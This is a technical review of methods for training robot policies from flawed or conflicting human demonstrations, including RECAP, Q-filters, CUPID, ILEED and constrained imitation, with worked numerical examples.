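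Filtering out flawed demonstrations could make a robot less reliable. Suppose a robot trained on clean demonstrations drops the cup in 10% of attempts because of small errors in its movements, and never recovers, so it succeeds 90% of the time. A robot trained on flawed demonstrations also copies the person's fumbles, which add an independent 10% chance of dropping the cup, so it drops the cup in 19% of attempts. If it recovers from nine drops out of ten, it succeeds 98% of the time. It succeeds more often than the first robot as long as it recovers from more than about 47% of its drops.

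This argument applies only to mistakes that the person later corrects. A recording that ends with the cup on the floor adds another fumble but no recovery to copy. Ideally, a policy would learn the correction without the fumble, and Hao and colleagues' method for continued training is a step toward this. It adds successful retries to the training data and gives more weight to their high-advantage steps, but uses attempts that never succeed only to train the value estimates.

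## Using measured success to overrule demonstrated actions

The value function that identifies the bad step in a failed attempt can also identify a bad step in a demonstration. If a robot can practice and check whether it reached the goal, it can estimate how well each demonstrated action works, compare it with other actions, and stop copying the person wherever another action works better.

### Reward and imitation in one loss

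Demonstrations can bring a practicing robot close enough to its goal to earn some reward, so many methods minimize a combined loss:

L(π) = −J(π) + λ D(π)

J(π) is the policy's average total reward, D(π) measures how far the policy is from the demonstrations, and λ sets how much imitation counts.

The imitation term helps at first but holds the robot back once it could do better than the demonstrator. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for the upper shelf and 0 for the lower one, three of four demonstrations turn toward the upper shelf, and D is the average behavior cloning loss. The policy that minimizes the combined loss chooses the upper shelf 87% of the time with λ = 1 and 98% of the time with λ = 0.1. More practice won't remove the remaining errors, because these policies already minimize the combined loss.

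Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, prove a general version of this. If the demonstrator is imperfect and some further conditions hold, every policy where the combined loss settles earns less than the best possible reward. Shrinking λ over time helps, but the loss stays distorted until λ reaches zero.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) introduced a well-known method of this kind, DQfD. It learns a value Q(s, a) for each action and picks the action with the highest value. Along with the usual losses for fitting Q to the rewards, it has an imitation loss:

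L_E = max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E), with the maximum taken over all actions a.

The demonstrated action is a_E, and the margin m(a) is zero for a_E and positive for every other action. The loss reaches zero only when the demonstrated action's value exceeds all the others by at least the margin. Suppose the person lowered the cup, but lowering has a value of 0.4 and lifting has a value of 0.7. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.4, so training raises the value of lowering and reduces the value of lifting, even though the evidence from the rewards favors lifting. DQfD keeps applying this loss to the demonstrations while the robot practices.

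Demonstrations contain no evidence about actions the demonstrators didn't take. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) explains that the margin loss keeps the values of those actions reasonable.

### Imitating only the better actions

The *Q-filter*, which Nair and colleagues describe in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), switches imitation on and off for each step:

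L_BC = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖² · 1[Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))]

The last factor is 1 if the demonstrated action a has a higher estimated value than the robot's own choice π(s), and 0 otherwise. If the person lowers the cup (estimated value 0.4) where the robot would lift it (0.7), the factor is 0 and the robot ignores that step. If the same person's grasp has a value of 0.6 and the robot's has 0.3, the robot still copies the grasp. The robot can therefore learn the grasp from a demonstration without also learning the wrong shelf, which would not be possible with a single weight for the whole recording.

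Since the values are estimates, a small difference may mean nothing. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance, so that the robot drops a demonstrated action only if it is clearly worse. In the shelf example, a 10% tolerance would require the demonstrated action to have a value above 0.63, so the robot would still ignore it. A 50% tolerance would lower the threshold to 0.35, and the robot would keep imitating the mistake.

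*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) removes the imitation term altogether. Its method, normalized actor-critic (NAC), turns the values into a policy in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. Each update that raises one action's value also lowers the values of the others, in proportion to their probabilities. If two actions are equally likely and the demonstrated one earns more than expected, its value rises and the other's falls by the same amount. NAC therefore follows the demonstrations by default but can abandon them when other actions earn more reward.

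In a small grid world with two paths to the goal, NAC and DQfD both learned the longer path from demonstrations that showed only that path. After practice, NAC switched to the shorter path, but DQfD did not.

One test in a racing game replaced 30%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrator's actions with the ones that a trained program rated worst. Performance dropped most with behavior cloning and somewhat less with DQfD, while NAC still performed well. With recordings from three amateur players, DQfD did better at first, but NAC soon overtook it. These results depend on a reward for every demonstrated step. The game supplied a detailed one, based on speed along the lane and a penalty for damage, whereas a success check at the end of a task gives much less information.

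### Staying close to the demonstrations, but not too close

Jing and colleagues keep the imitation term but turn it into a limit. Their policy maximizes J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d, where D measures the difference between how often the policy and the demonstrator visit each situation and take each action. When D exceeds d, training moves the policy back toward the demonstrations; otherwise, it considers only the reward. The tolerance d grows by a fixed percentage each round, so the demonstrations have less influence over time. At 0.2% per round, one of the rates they tested, d doubles in about 350 rounds.

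The tests covered six simulated control tasks with sparse rewards and one imperfect demonstration per task. The largest differences were in the task where a four-legged robot had to walk. The demonstration for that task earned a total reward of 1,942.

| Training | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Reward only | −2,333 |
| Imitation only | 968 |
| Imitation first, then reward | −5,377 |
| Fixed imitation penalty | −3,711 |
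| Shrinking imitation penalty | −117 |
| Growing tolerance | 2,646 |

The robot outperformed its demonstrator only when the tolerance grew. A fixed tolerance was hard to choose, because a large one had almost no effect and a very small one kept the robot too close to the demonstrator's mistakes. The limit applies to the policy as a whole, so it can't single out a bad step as the Q-filter can.

A robot can also use the places that a demonstration passes through and find its own way between them. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, do this with a method called Cago:

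1. The program counts how often the robot has come close to each state in a demonstration.
2. It finds the last state that the robot has reached often, for example 100 times.
3. It picks a goal at random from the states around that one. If the robot often reaches step 80 of a 200-step demonstration, the goal might come from anywhere between steps 60 and 100.
4. The robot tries to reach the goal, then explores from there.

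The goal-conditioned policy trains inside a learned simulation, where it earns more reward the fewer steps it seems to need to reach the goal. It can take different actions from the demonstrator's, but the exploration in step 4 uses a behavior-cloned policy, and learning was slower without it. With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, Cago generally learned faster and succeeded more often than competing methods on 11 difficult manipulation tasks. It did much worse when it always aimed for the final state instead.

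Cago takes its intermediate goals from the demonstrations, so if they pass over the laptop, the robot's learned route will too. It also predicts the goal in a new situation with a network trained on the demonstrations' final states. If most demonstrations end on the lower shelf, the network will learn to predict the lower shelf, and the robot will get better at reaching the wrong shelf.

### RECAP

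These ideas now work on large robot models. A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a report from the company Physical Intelligence, train one with a method called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks. For each new task, it starts with demonstrations of that task and then repeats three steps:

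1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A person may also take over during an attempt to correct a mistake.
2. A value function trains on all the data collected so far.
3. The program uses the value function to label each action as good or poor, and the policy trains on the actions together with their labels.

The outcome labels become a reward of −1 for every step, plus a large penalty at the end of a failure. The value of a situation that leads to success is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The value function predicts this number, rescaled to between −1 and 0, from the camera images and the instruction.

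The advantage of an action is

A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now),

where V is the value and N is usually 50. Suppose the robot expects to need 500 more steps. If it expects to need only 400 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 400 + 500 = 50, because it has saved 50 steps. If it fumbles and expects to need 520, the advantage is −70.

The program reduces this number to a yes-or-no label I, which is positive if A is above a threshold for the task. The policy gets the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and trains with the loss

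L = −log π(a | o, ℓ) − α log π(a | I, o, ℓ),

where o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction and α balances the two terms. In practice, the program simply leaves the label out of 30% of the examples. When the robot is put to work, its input always contains "Advantage: positive".

For the first stage of training, Amin and colleagues set RECAP's thresholds to label about 30% of the human demonstrators' steps "positive" and the rest "negative". For a new task, RECAP starts by treating all the demonstrations as positive. In later rounds, it usually labels about 40% of the robot's own steps as positive.

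RECAP trains on both good and bad data, and the label keeps the policy from confusing them. Some reviews wrongly state that it discards failures. *ExToken* (2026) also describes it as learning from both good and poor attempts. Advantage-weighted regression, which Amin and colleagues compare with RECAP, gives poor actions so little weight that it largely ignores them.

The improved policy is

π_new(a | o, ℓ) ∝ π_ref(a | o, ℓ) · [π_ref(a | I, o, ℓ) / π_ref(a | o, ℓ)]^β,

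where π_ref imitates the collected data and I is positive. The ratio is above 1 for actions that are more common among the positive steps than in the data as a whole. With β = 1, the formula reduces to the policy with a positive label as input. A larger β exaggerates the difference.

In the earlier example of tossing the cup or placing it on the shelf, suppose successful attempts get positive labels. With β = 1, the policy succeeds 24% of the time, the same as after relabeling. With β = 2, it tosses the cup in only 26% of attempts and succeeds 39% of the time. Amin and colleagues mostly used β = 1 and adjusted the threshold instead, because a high β can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

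In theory, the new policy is at least as good as the old one, provided that the label depends on an action's true advantage. Every toss would then be labeled negative and every placement positive. RECAP estimates the advantage from a single attempt, so a lucky toss can still get a positive label. The same bias affects relabeling, and further rounds of practice reduce it in the same way.

In the experiments, a two-armed robot folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. Adding practice data more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections, raised successes per hour by 50%.

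Advantage-weighted regression and PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, did much worse on the same data. Advantage-weighted regression succeeded fairly often but worked slowly. The comparison supports giving the policy a label instead of a weight, but it covers only one laundry task.

### Later work on RECAP

*SOP* (2026) uses RECAP to train one policy on several tasks, with a separate threshold for each because the tasks differ in length. Other successors to RECAP try to give the robot better information about how to recover from mistakes.

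*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first cuts each recovery out of its recording and treats it as a separate demonstration, so the robot learns the recovery without the mistake that led to it. A second stage trains on the full recordings, with a number from 0 to 1 for each step. Successful steps and recoveries get 1, and the mistakes before recoveries get 0. Steps in an attempt that never succeeds get an estimate of progress multiplied by (1 − t/T)³, where t/T is the fraction of the attempt elapsed. That factor is 0.73 a tenth of the way through and 0.13 at the halfway point, so the policy can still learn from a good start.

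At test time, the policy's input is always 1. On a towel-folding task, changing it to 0 lowered success from 73% to 47%, which suggests that the policy had learned what the number meant. In trials where a person disturbed the robot, RePO-VLA succeeded 65% of the time and RECAP 60%. Without disturbances, RECAP led 75% to 70%. Each of these four rates comes from 20 trials, so both differences amount to a single trial. This version of RECAP learned only from recorded data, without rounds of practice.

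Labelling an action as poor doesn't supply a better one. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds better actions for failed attempts using models trained on videos of people handling objects. One model predicts what an action will lead to, and another estimates progress toward the goal. For each situation in a failed attempt, the program finds a similar situation in a successful one and uses it to generate possible actions. It then trains the policy on the action with the best predicted outcome.

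Two rounds of 20 attempts per task raised average success across seven real tasks from 40% to 81%, with no human corrections. On five of those tasks, the method reached 85.3%, compared with 61.3% for RECAP. RECAP was tested without the human corrections it can use, so the comparison mainly measures how much the repairs add without human help.

Choosing well among the possible actions was essential. When the robot tried the repairs in 30 situations where it had previously failed, the top-ranked action led to success 63% of the time and the lowest-ranked one 3%. Training on randomly chosen actions gave 52.0%, worse than the 62.7% from training without any repairs.

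Chen and colleagues also tried RECAP on a model that has no input for the label. For this model they did drop the negative steps, and the success rate was 68.0%, compared with 88.0% when they added the repairs.

### When the value estimates are wrong

All these methods depend on their estimates of value, which are least accurate where the robot has little data. Suppose a robot with a Q-filter has never tossed a cup, and its network estimates the value of tossing at 0.7. If the demonstrated placement has a value of 0.6, the filter will reject a good action because of a wrong estimate. A robot that practices will correct the estimate after dropping some cups, but one that learns only from recordings will not. Gao and colleagues report that ordinary Q-learning failed completely when it trained only on demonstrations.

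RECAP partly avoids the problem by comparing the situations before and after an action that really happened, so it never estimates the value of an action that nobody tried. However, it can only promote actions already in the data. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the robot explores little, relying on randomness in its policy and on human corrections to discover anything new.

More detailed labels also need more data. With 50 recorded recoveries per task, RePO-VLA's second stage lowered the policy's success rate under disturbances from 37.5% to 30%. With four times as many recoveries, the success rate on two of the tasks was 75% after the second stage, compared with 40% after the first.

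The repair method can go wrong when an attempt can't be saved. Chen and colleagues examined 37 failed attempts, including eight in which the robot could no longer complete the task. In those eight, the program still accepted "repairs" for 18% of the video frames after the mistake and trained on them. These repairs made up about 7% of all the repairs in the sample.

### When the goal leaves something out

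Better estimates can't help if the measure of success is incomplete. Suppose the success check tests only whether the cup is on the upper shelf. In half of the recordings, the cup goes over the laptop and the task takes 60 steps. In the other half, it goes around the laptop and the task takes 100. The average is 80 steps, so at the start the shortcut has an advantage of 20 and the detour an advantage of −20. With a threshold of zero, RECAP will label every shortcut positive and every detour negative. The robot will then always carry the cup over the laptop, even though the teachers deliberately avoided this in half of the recordings.

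The other methods have the same weakness. A Q-filter will stop imitating the detour as soon as the robot finds the shortcut, and Jing and colleagues' growing tolerance will eventually allow the shortcut. In Gao and colleagues' grid world, the longer path was a mistake, so DQfD should have left it. If the demonstrators had taken that path to avoid walking across somebody's garden, DQfD would have been the only method to avoid the garden too.

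Adding the missing condition to the success check can work very well. Amin and colleagues' robot often failed to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up. They made the collar's position a requirement for success, and after two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot met the stricter standard 97% of the time. Their espresso task also counted spilled coffee as a failure. But someone had to think of both requirements first. If the stated goal is wrong, for example because the upper shelf is loose, practice will only make the robot more reliable at achieving the wrong goal.

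RECAP does let people overrule the value function in one case, because it labels every human correction as positive, whatever its estimated advantage. A person who steers the arm around the laptop during practice can therefore teach the detour even though it takes longer. The rule assumes corrections are always good, so the robot will learn a careless one just as readily.

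## Demonstrations that disagree with one another

RECAP treats every human correction as right, but two people may correct a robot in opposite directions. If they are steering it along two equally good routes, the robot should learn both and follow one at a time. If one person is less skilled, the robot should rely more on the other person's corrections. If they want different results, the robot should treat their recordings as demonstrations of different tasks.

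### Two good routes

Suppose one person steers the cup left of the lamp (−1) and another steers it right (+1). A policy that outputs a single number m and trains on squared error has the loss

(m + 1)² + (m − 1)² = 2m² + 2,

which is smallest at m = 0, straight into the lamp. Copying either person exactly would double the loss, from 2 to 4. Discarding one route would prevent the collision, but Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, point out that the robot may need the discarded route when an obstacle blocks the other.

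A policy can keep both routes if it outputs a probability distribution with more than one peak. One way to do this is to give the policy a hidden code for the chosen route as an extra input, as Lynch and colleagues did for their recordings of play. During training, an encoder turns each demonstrated action into a code, and the policy reproduces the action from the state and the code. After training, the robot has no demonstrated action to encode, so the program draws a code at random. The loss therefore includes a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the encoder's codes close to the distribution used for the random draws.

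Datres and colleagues prove that with the usual form of this penalty, the code carries at most C/β nats of information about the action, where C is a constant. Distinguishing K equally common routes takes log K nats, or 0.69 for two routes, so a large β makes the policy mix up the routes. A small β keeps them distinct, but the random codes may be unlike those used in training.

*Diffusion* and *flow* policies start with random noise and turn it into an action in several steps. Some noise values become left turns and others right turns, but if the conversion is smooth, values near the border become something in between. Suppose the program draws u from a standard bell curve and steers by L·u, capped at 1 in either direction, where a larger L makes the transition from left to right sharper. If steering between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the lamp, the program hits it 38% of the time with L = 1 and 4%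 of the time with L = 10. A policy that keeps many separate routes therefore needs sharp transitions between them. Predicting a short sequence of actions at once also helps, so that the robot doesn't turn left at one step and right at the next.

This kind of averaging seems to cause little trouble on standard benchmarks. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow policies with squared-error policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks for both. The flow policies did clearly better only on a few tasks that require high precision. Averaging 64 of a flow policy's possible actions lowered success only from 97% to 95% at pushing a T-shaped block and from 80% to 76% at hanging up a tool. The drop should have been much larger if those actions went around an obstacle on both sides. Even in a position where the robot could push the block equally well from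 either side, every sampled path went the same way.

Pan and colleagues also recorded new demonstrations from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. The flow policy still led with these demonstrations, 72% to 64%, so disagreement can't explain its whole advantage. Its lead was larger with the original human demonstrations, 78% to 58%, so disagreement may explain part of it. Datres and colleagues found few situations in standard simulated benchmarks where the demonstrations split between distinct actions, though their own tests with several valid routes, including one on a real robot, supported their analysis. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a squared-error policy will succeed when demonstrations take different routes.

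### Unequal skill

The best-known recordings of people with different levels of skill come from robomimic, a benchmark that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Two "better" operators, two "okay" ones and two "worse" ones each recorded 50 demonstrations per task by controlling a simulated robot arm. Researchers still use the data. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for example, trains on 900 of these demonstrations from three tasks.

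Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use the recordings to test ILEED, which learns a policy and each person's skill together. It needs to know who made each demonstration, but not how good anyone is. The skill of person i in state s is

ρ_i(s) = σ(f(s) · ω_i),

where f(s) is a list of numbers for the abilities that the state calls for, ω_i is a matching list for the person's abilities, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. If there are n possible actions, the model of the person is

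π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / n.

A person with a skill of 1 follows the ideal policy π, and a person with a skill of 0 chooses at random. For continuous movements, lower skill means a wider spread around the ideal action. Training adjusts π, f and ω together to minimize −Σ log π_i(a | s) over all the demonstrations, and the robot then uses π.

Suppose Ann lifts the cup toward the upper shelf twice, while Ben lifts it once and lowers it once. Behavior cloning would lift it 75% of the time. ILEED fits the data best with a skill of 1 for Ann, a skill of 0 for Ben and an ideal policy that always lifts. If Ann and Ben had each lifted the cup three times out of four, two explanations would fit equally well: a policy that always lifts, with a skill of 0.5 for both, or a policy that lifts 75% of the time, with a skill of 1 for both. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can recover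 the right policy, but only if f is already known and the states share abilities in a suitable way.

The table shows success rates, in percent, at putting a square nut on a peg. The standard method is behavior cloning with a memory of recent steps.

| Operators | Demonstrations | Standard | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay | 100 | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better | 100 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
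| Worse and okay | 200 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All | 300 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

Operators' skill clearly matters when the number of demonstrations is the same. But adding the worst operators' recordings to those of the best raised the standard method's success rate from 66.0% to 73.3%. ILEED's lead shrank as the data grew, and it had no lead when trained on all six operators, the case it was designed for.

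In a simulated obstacle course with ten demonstrators, only one of them competent, ILEED, which estimates each demonstrator's skill, earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavior cloning. However, cloning earned only 0.63 when all ten were competent, so the skill estimates can't explain the whole gap. A better test of skill estimation used three demonstrators, each an expert at a different one of three tasks. When they acted well only 10% of the time outside their specialty, ILEED scored 0.80 and the best demonstrator 0.58. ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of chess players by strength from their endgames alone, with skill estimates from 0.921 to 0.933.

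### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Newer methods score individual demonstrations instead of people, and drop the ones with low scores. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, present DemInf, which needs only the recordings. It estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the *mutual information* between states and actions:

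I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S).

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) measures how varied they remain once the state is known. By this measure, a good dataset contains many different actions, each easy to predict from the state. If people pass the lamp equally often on each side, H(A | S) at that point is one bit, and if they all go left, it is zero.

DemInf scores whole demonstrations because filtering out single steps would remove necessary but unpredictable moments, such as the exact time to close the gripper. On robomimic's task of moving a can, dropping low-scoring demonstrations raised success by more than 10% over training on all of them. In a real-robot task of putting a pen in a cup, half of the demonstrations were deliberately poor, yet training on the full set worked slightly better than training on the half that DemInf scored higher. Hejna and colleagues suggest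 that this harder task needed more data, even poor data. DemInf also assumes that every demonstration succeeds, and it can give long pauses high scores because they are predictable.

Predictable demonstrations may still be hard for a robot to copy. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, give the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, which a person can manage but a robot may not. Their method, Demo-SCORE, uses the robot's own attempts to find such cases:

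1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, and let the robot attempt the task at several points during training.
2. Train small classifiers to predict from a state whether the attempt succeeded, and keep the one that predicts best on attempts from the end of training.
3. Average the classifier's predictions over each demonstration, and drop the demonstrations that score below a threshold.
4. Train a new policy on the rest.

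On a simulated square-peg task, Demo-SCORE dropped between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture of strategies. Average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4% with 400 attempts, and to 92.0% with fewer than 100. On four tasks with a real robot, the average gain was almost 30 percentage points. In one of these tasks, Demo-SCORE mostly removed demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above instead of from the side, a difference a human reviewer could easily overlook.

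A state that often appears in failed attempts isn't necessarily the cause of the failure. The method from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that judges demonstrations by the robot's own success addresses this. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) first presented it in *CUPID*, and it shares that paper's name. The score of a demonstration is

average over attempts of (R / H) · Σ influence(demonstrated step, attempted action),

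where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, H is the number of steps, and the sum covers every pairing of a demonstrated step with an attempted action. The influence is the estimated change in the log-probability of the attempted action if the demonstrated step counted slightly more in training. A demonstration loses points for making the actions in failed attempts more likely.

In one test, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle by sliding it or by first lifting it into place. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. Agia and colleagues then changed how weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and always failed. Policies trained on data filtered by CUPID succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Demo-SCORE had no successful attempts to learn from, and DemInf wrongly scored the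 more varied lifting demonstrations as poor, so its policy kept sliding the bin.

How much data CUPID could drop varied greatly across robomimic's tasks. Lifting a cube needed only about 15% of the demonstrations. On a difficult two-arm task, a version of CUPID that also scored the consistency of each demonstration's influence used less than a third of the data and beat a published policy of the same type. But on the square nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, whereas DemInf's filtered data had produced a better policy than the full dataset. The CUPID experiments started with about 200 of the 300 demonstrations and trained a diffusion policy, while the DemInf experiments started with all 300 and trained a simpler policy. Whether a demonstration is worth keeping seems to depend on the learner and on what else is in the data, and none of these methods fully accounts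 for how demonstrations work together.

### Changing the demonstrated actions

Confidence weights and filters can't correct an action that is nearly right. Counter-BC, the method that Sagheb and Losey derive from their analysis of behavior cloning, lets the learner replace each demonstrated action with a nearby one. It minimizes

L(θ) = − Σ Σ π̂(a′ | s) log π_θ(a′ | s).

The first sum covers the demonstrated pairs (s, a), and the second covers sampled actions a′ within a distance Δ of a. π̂ is the policy restricted to those actions and rescaled so its probabilities sum to one. The loss is low when the policy confidently chooses any action within Δ of a, even if the person took a different one.

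Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a policy with this freedom tends to act consistently across nearby states. Suppose a person steers by 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 in three almost identical situations. Behavior cloning may learn to swerve, but with Δ = 0.4, always steering by 0.7 is an acceptable explanation of all three. Setting Δ to zero gives ordinary behavior cloning, and making it very large lets the policy ignore the demonstrations.

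Sagheb and Losey asked 20 people to teach a robot arm to play air hockey with a joystick. Each practiced for a few minutes and then recorded two minutes of play, which included missed and badly aimed shots. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained policies on samples of 200 to 3,200 steps, with ten rounds of training and testing per sample size. Counter-BC's policies hit the puck more often on average, and took less time per hit, than policies from behavior cloning and two methods that weight the demonstrated actions. They also moved the arm less per hit than two of the three. The exception was a simplified version of ILEED, whose policies kept the arm near its starting position and often missed the puck. That version also had no information about who had made each demonstration, so this was not a fair test of ILEED itself.

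Counter-BC's success rate on robomimic's can task was 21% higher in relative terms than behavior cloning's, but training took about five times as long. A method that favors the most common action sometimes did better in simulations where the demonstrator usually acted perfectly but made occasional random errors.

The simplest explanation of the demonstrations is misleading when they differ for a reason. If passing the lamp takes steering of only −0.3 or +0.3, then zero is within 0.4 of both, and driving straight into the lamp counts as a good explanation of both demonstrations. With steering of −1 and +1, no single action is close enough to both, and Sagheb and Losey expect the policy to settle on one side. Counter-BC may also straighten a slight bend around the laptop, because it can't distinguish the bend from an unsteady hand. A smaller Δ preserves such details but leaves more of the real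 errors in place.

### Different aims

All these remedies assume that everyone is trying to do the same thing. Suppose Ann puts the cup on the upper shelf three times and Ben puts it on the lower shelf five times. Under ILEED's model with two possible actions, the best explanation is that Ben is a perfect expert and Ann chooses at random, which gives the data a probability of 1/8. If Ann were the expert and Ben chose at random, the probability would be 1/32. The model would therefore treat Ann's different aim as a lack of skill, and the robot would always use the lower shelf. Sagheb and Losey warn that Counter-BC would also probably settle on one task, and recommend separating the demonstrations by intent first.

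Babeş and colleagues described a way to do this in *Apprenticeship learning about multiple intentions* (2011). It combines inverse reinforcement learning with clustering:

1. Choose a number of aims, and give each one an initial reward function.
2. For each demonstration, calculate the probability that it belongs to each aim.
3. Refit each reward function to all the demonstrations, counting each in proportion to its probability of belonging to that aim.
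4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 2, the probability of aim j is proportional to q_j · Π P(a | s, aim j), where q_j is the estimated share of demonstrations with that aim and the product runs over the steps of the demonstration. With noisy rationality, even weak preferences add up. For example, a demonstration might contain five choices that each have a probability of 73% if the person wants the upper shelf and 27% if they want the lower one. If both aims are equally common, the odds in favor of the upper shelf are about 148 to 1.

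Clustering can separate the aims only if each demonstration shows several such choices. If each of the eight demonstrations showed only one choice, two groups with opposite aims would fit the data exactly as well as one group that picks the upper shelf three times in eight. The number of aims is also hard to choose, because a model with one more aim can always fit the data at least as well.

In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf make assumptions about how different aims are related, so that demonstrations of one aim can help infer another. Beliaev and colleagues note that methods for learning from several experts or tasks often assume flawless demonstrations. In real recordings, people may differ in both skill and aim, and a group of similar demonstrations could reflect either a shared aim or a shared mistake.

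A stated goal makes demonstrations much easier to separate when their aims differ in outcome. Checking the final state separates Ann's demonstrations from Ben's without clustering, and hindsight relabeling can turn Ben's into examples for the lower shelf. Clustering is still useful for aims that differ only in manner, such as speed or distance from other objects.

### Choosing between successful manners

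The paths to the left and right of the lamp both end on the upper shelf, so checking the demonstrations for success gives no reason to prefer either. If the robot practices, it may succeed 95% of the time on the left and 85% on the right. CUPID and Demo-SCORE would then tend to favor the left. That is a sensible default for a person who cares only where the cup ends up, but someone who always passes on the right to avoid the lamp's cord would probably accept a few more failures.

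People's judgments of quality can also differ from measured success. On robomimic, DemInf kept the demonstrations from the operators with the highest ratings, yet CUPID's policies succeeded at least as often with demonstrations from lower-rated operators. That result is a reason to trust measured success when judging how reliably a robot can do the task, but it isn't evidence about which way of doing the task people would rather watch or live with. Filtering out the less reliable way prevents users from choosing it later, whereas designers can preserve that choice by grouping the demonstrations by how the task is done and giving the policy the group as an input.

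## Enforcing a stated constraint that demonstrations break

A stated constraint can rule out a route that most people demonstrated and that always reaches the goal. If the person says "never over the laptop", the robot should not take the shortcut over the laptop, however often it appears in the recordings. Dropping those recordings is the simplest fix, but they may be most of the data, and they still contain good grasps and placements. Relabeling them as requests for the shortcut would keep them, but it wouldn't limit what the policy does. The alternatives are to build the constraint into training or to check each action while the robot works.

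### The constrained problem

Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, look for the policy that solves this problem:

maximize J_R(π), subject to J_D(π) ≤ h_D and J_C(π) ≤ h_C.

J_R is the expected total reward. J_D measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the demonstrator's, summed over the states the policy visits. J_C is the expected total cost, where a cost function assigns a cost to each violation. h_D and h_C are the limits on J_D and J_C. There can also be several costs, each with its own limit, as in the definition in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025).

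J_C is an average, so a robot can meet the limit and still have some bad runs. Suppose each step with the cup over the laptop has a cost of 1, and the limit is 5. A robot that holds the cup over the laptop in only one run out of four, for 20 steps, has an average cost of 5 and meets the limit. This may be acceptable if the cost measures brake wear, but not if it measures the risk of spilling coffee on a keyboard.

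A stricter kind of constraint applies at every step:

π(s) ∈ C(s) for every state s that the robot visits,

where C(s) is the set of safe actions in s. The definition of "safe" has to look ahead, because a fast-moving arm can be clear of the laptop and already unable to stop in time. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, therefore count an action as safe only if it leads to a state from which the system can stay within its limits indefinitely.

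### Penalty or projection

Suppose the demonstrator carries the cup over the laptop 60% of the time, and the policy does so with probability p. The obvious approach is to add a penalty to the behavior cloning loss:

L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p) + λp.

With λ = 0, the best p is 60%. With λ = 5, it is still 11%. Reaching 10% requires a λ of about 5.6, and reaching 1% requires about 60. No finite λ brings p to zero, because the first term grows without limit as p approaches zero. The right λ also depends on the demonstrator. If the demonstrator had taken the shortcut 90% of the time, a λ of 5.6 would leave the policy taking it 16% of the time.

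Projection replaces the policy with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. If the limit is 10%, projection gives a p of 10%, and if the limit is zero, it gives zero, whether the demonstrator took the shortcut 60% or 90% of the time. (The distance has to stay finite at zero, which rules out the cloning loss itself as the measure.)

The same problem arises with movements. Suppose a demonstrated path enters the forbidden area by 10 cm, and the loss is the squared distance from that path plus λ times the squared distance into the area. The best path then enters the area by 10/(1 + λ) cm, which is 1 cm for λ = 9 and 1 mm for λ = 99. Cao and Borrelli prove a general version of this. A squared penalty has zero slope at the edge of the safe set, so it does not offset the demonstrations' pull into the forbidden area there.

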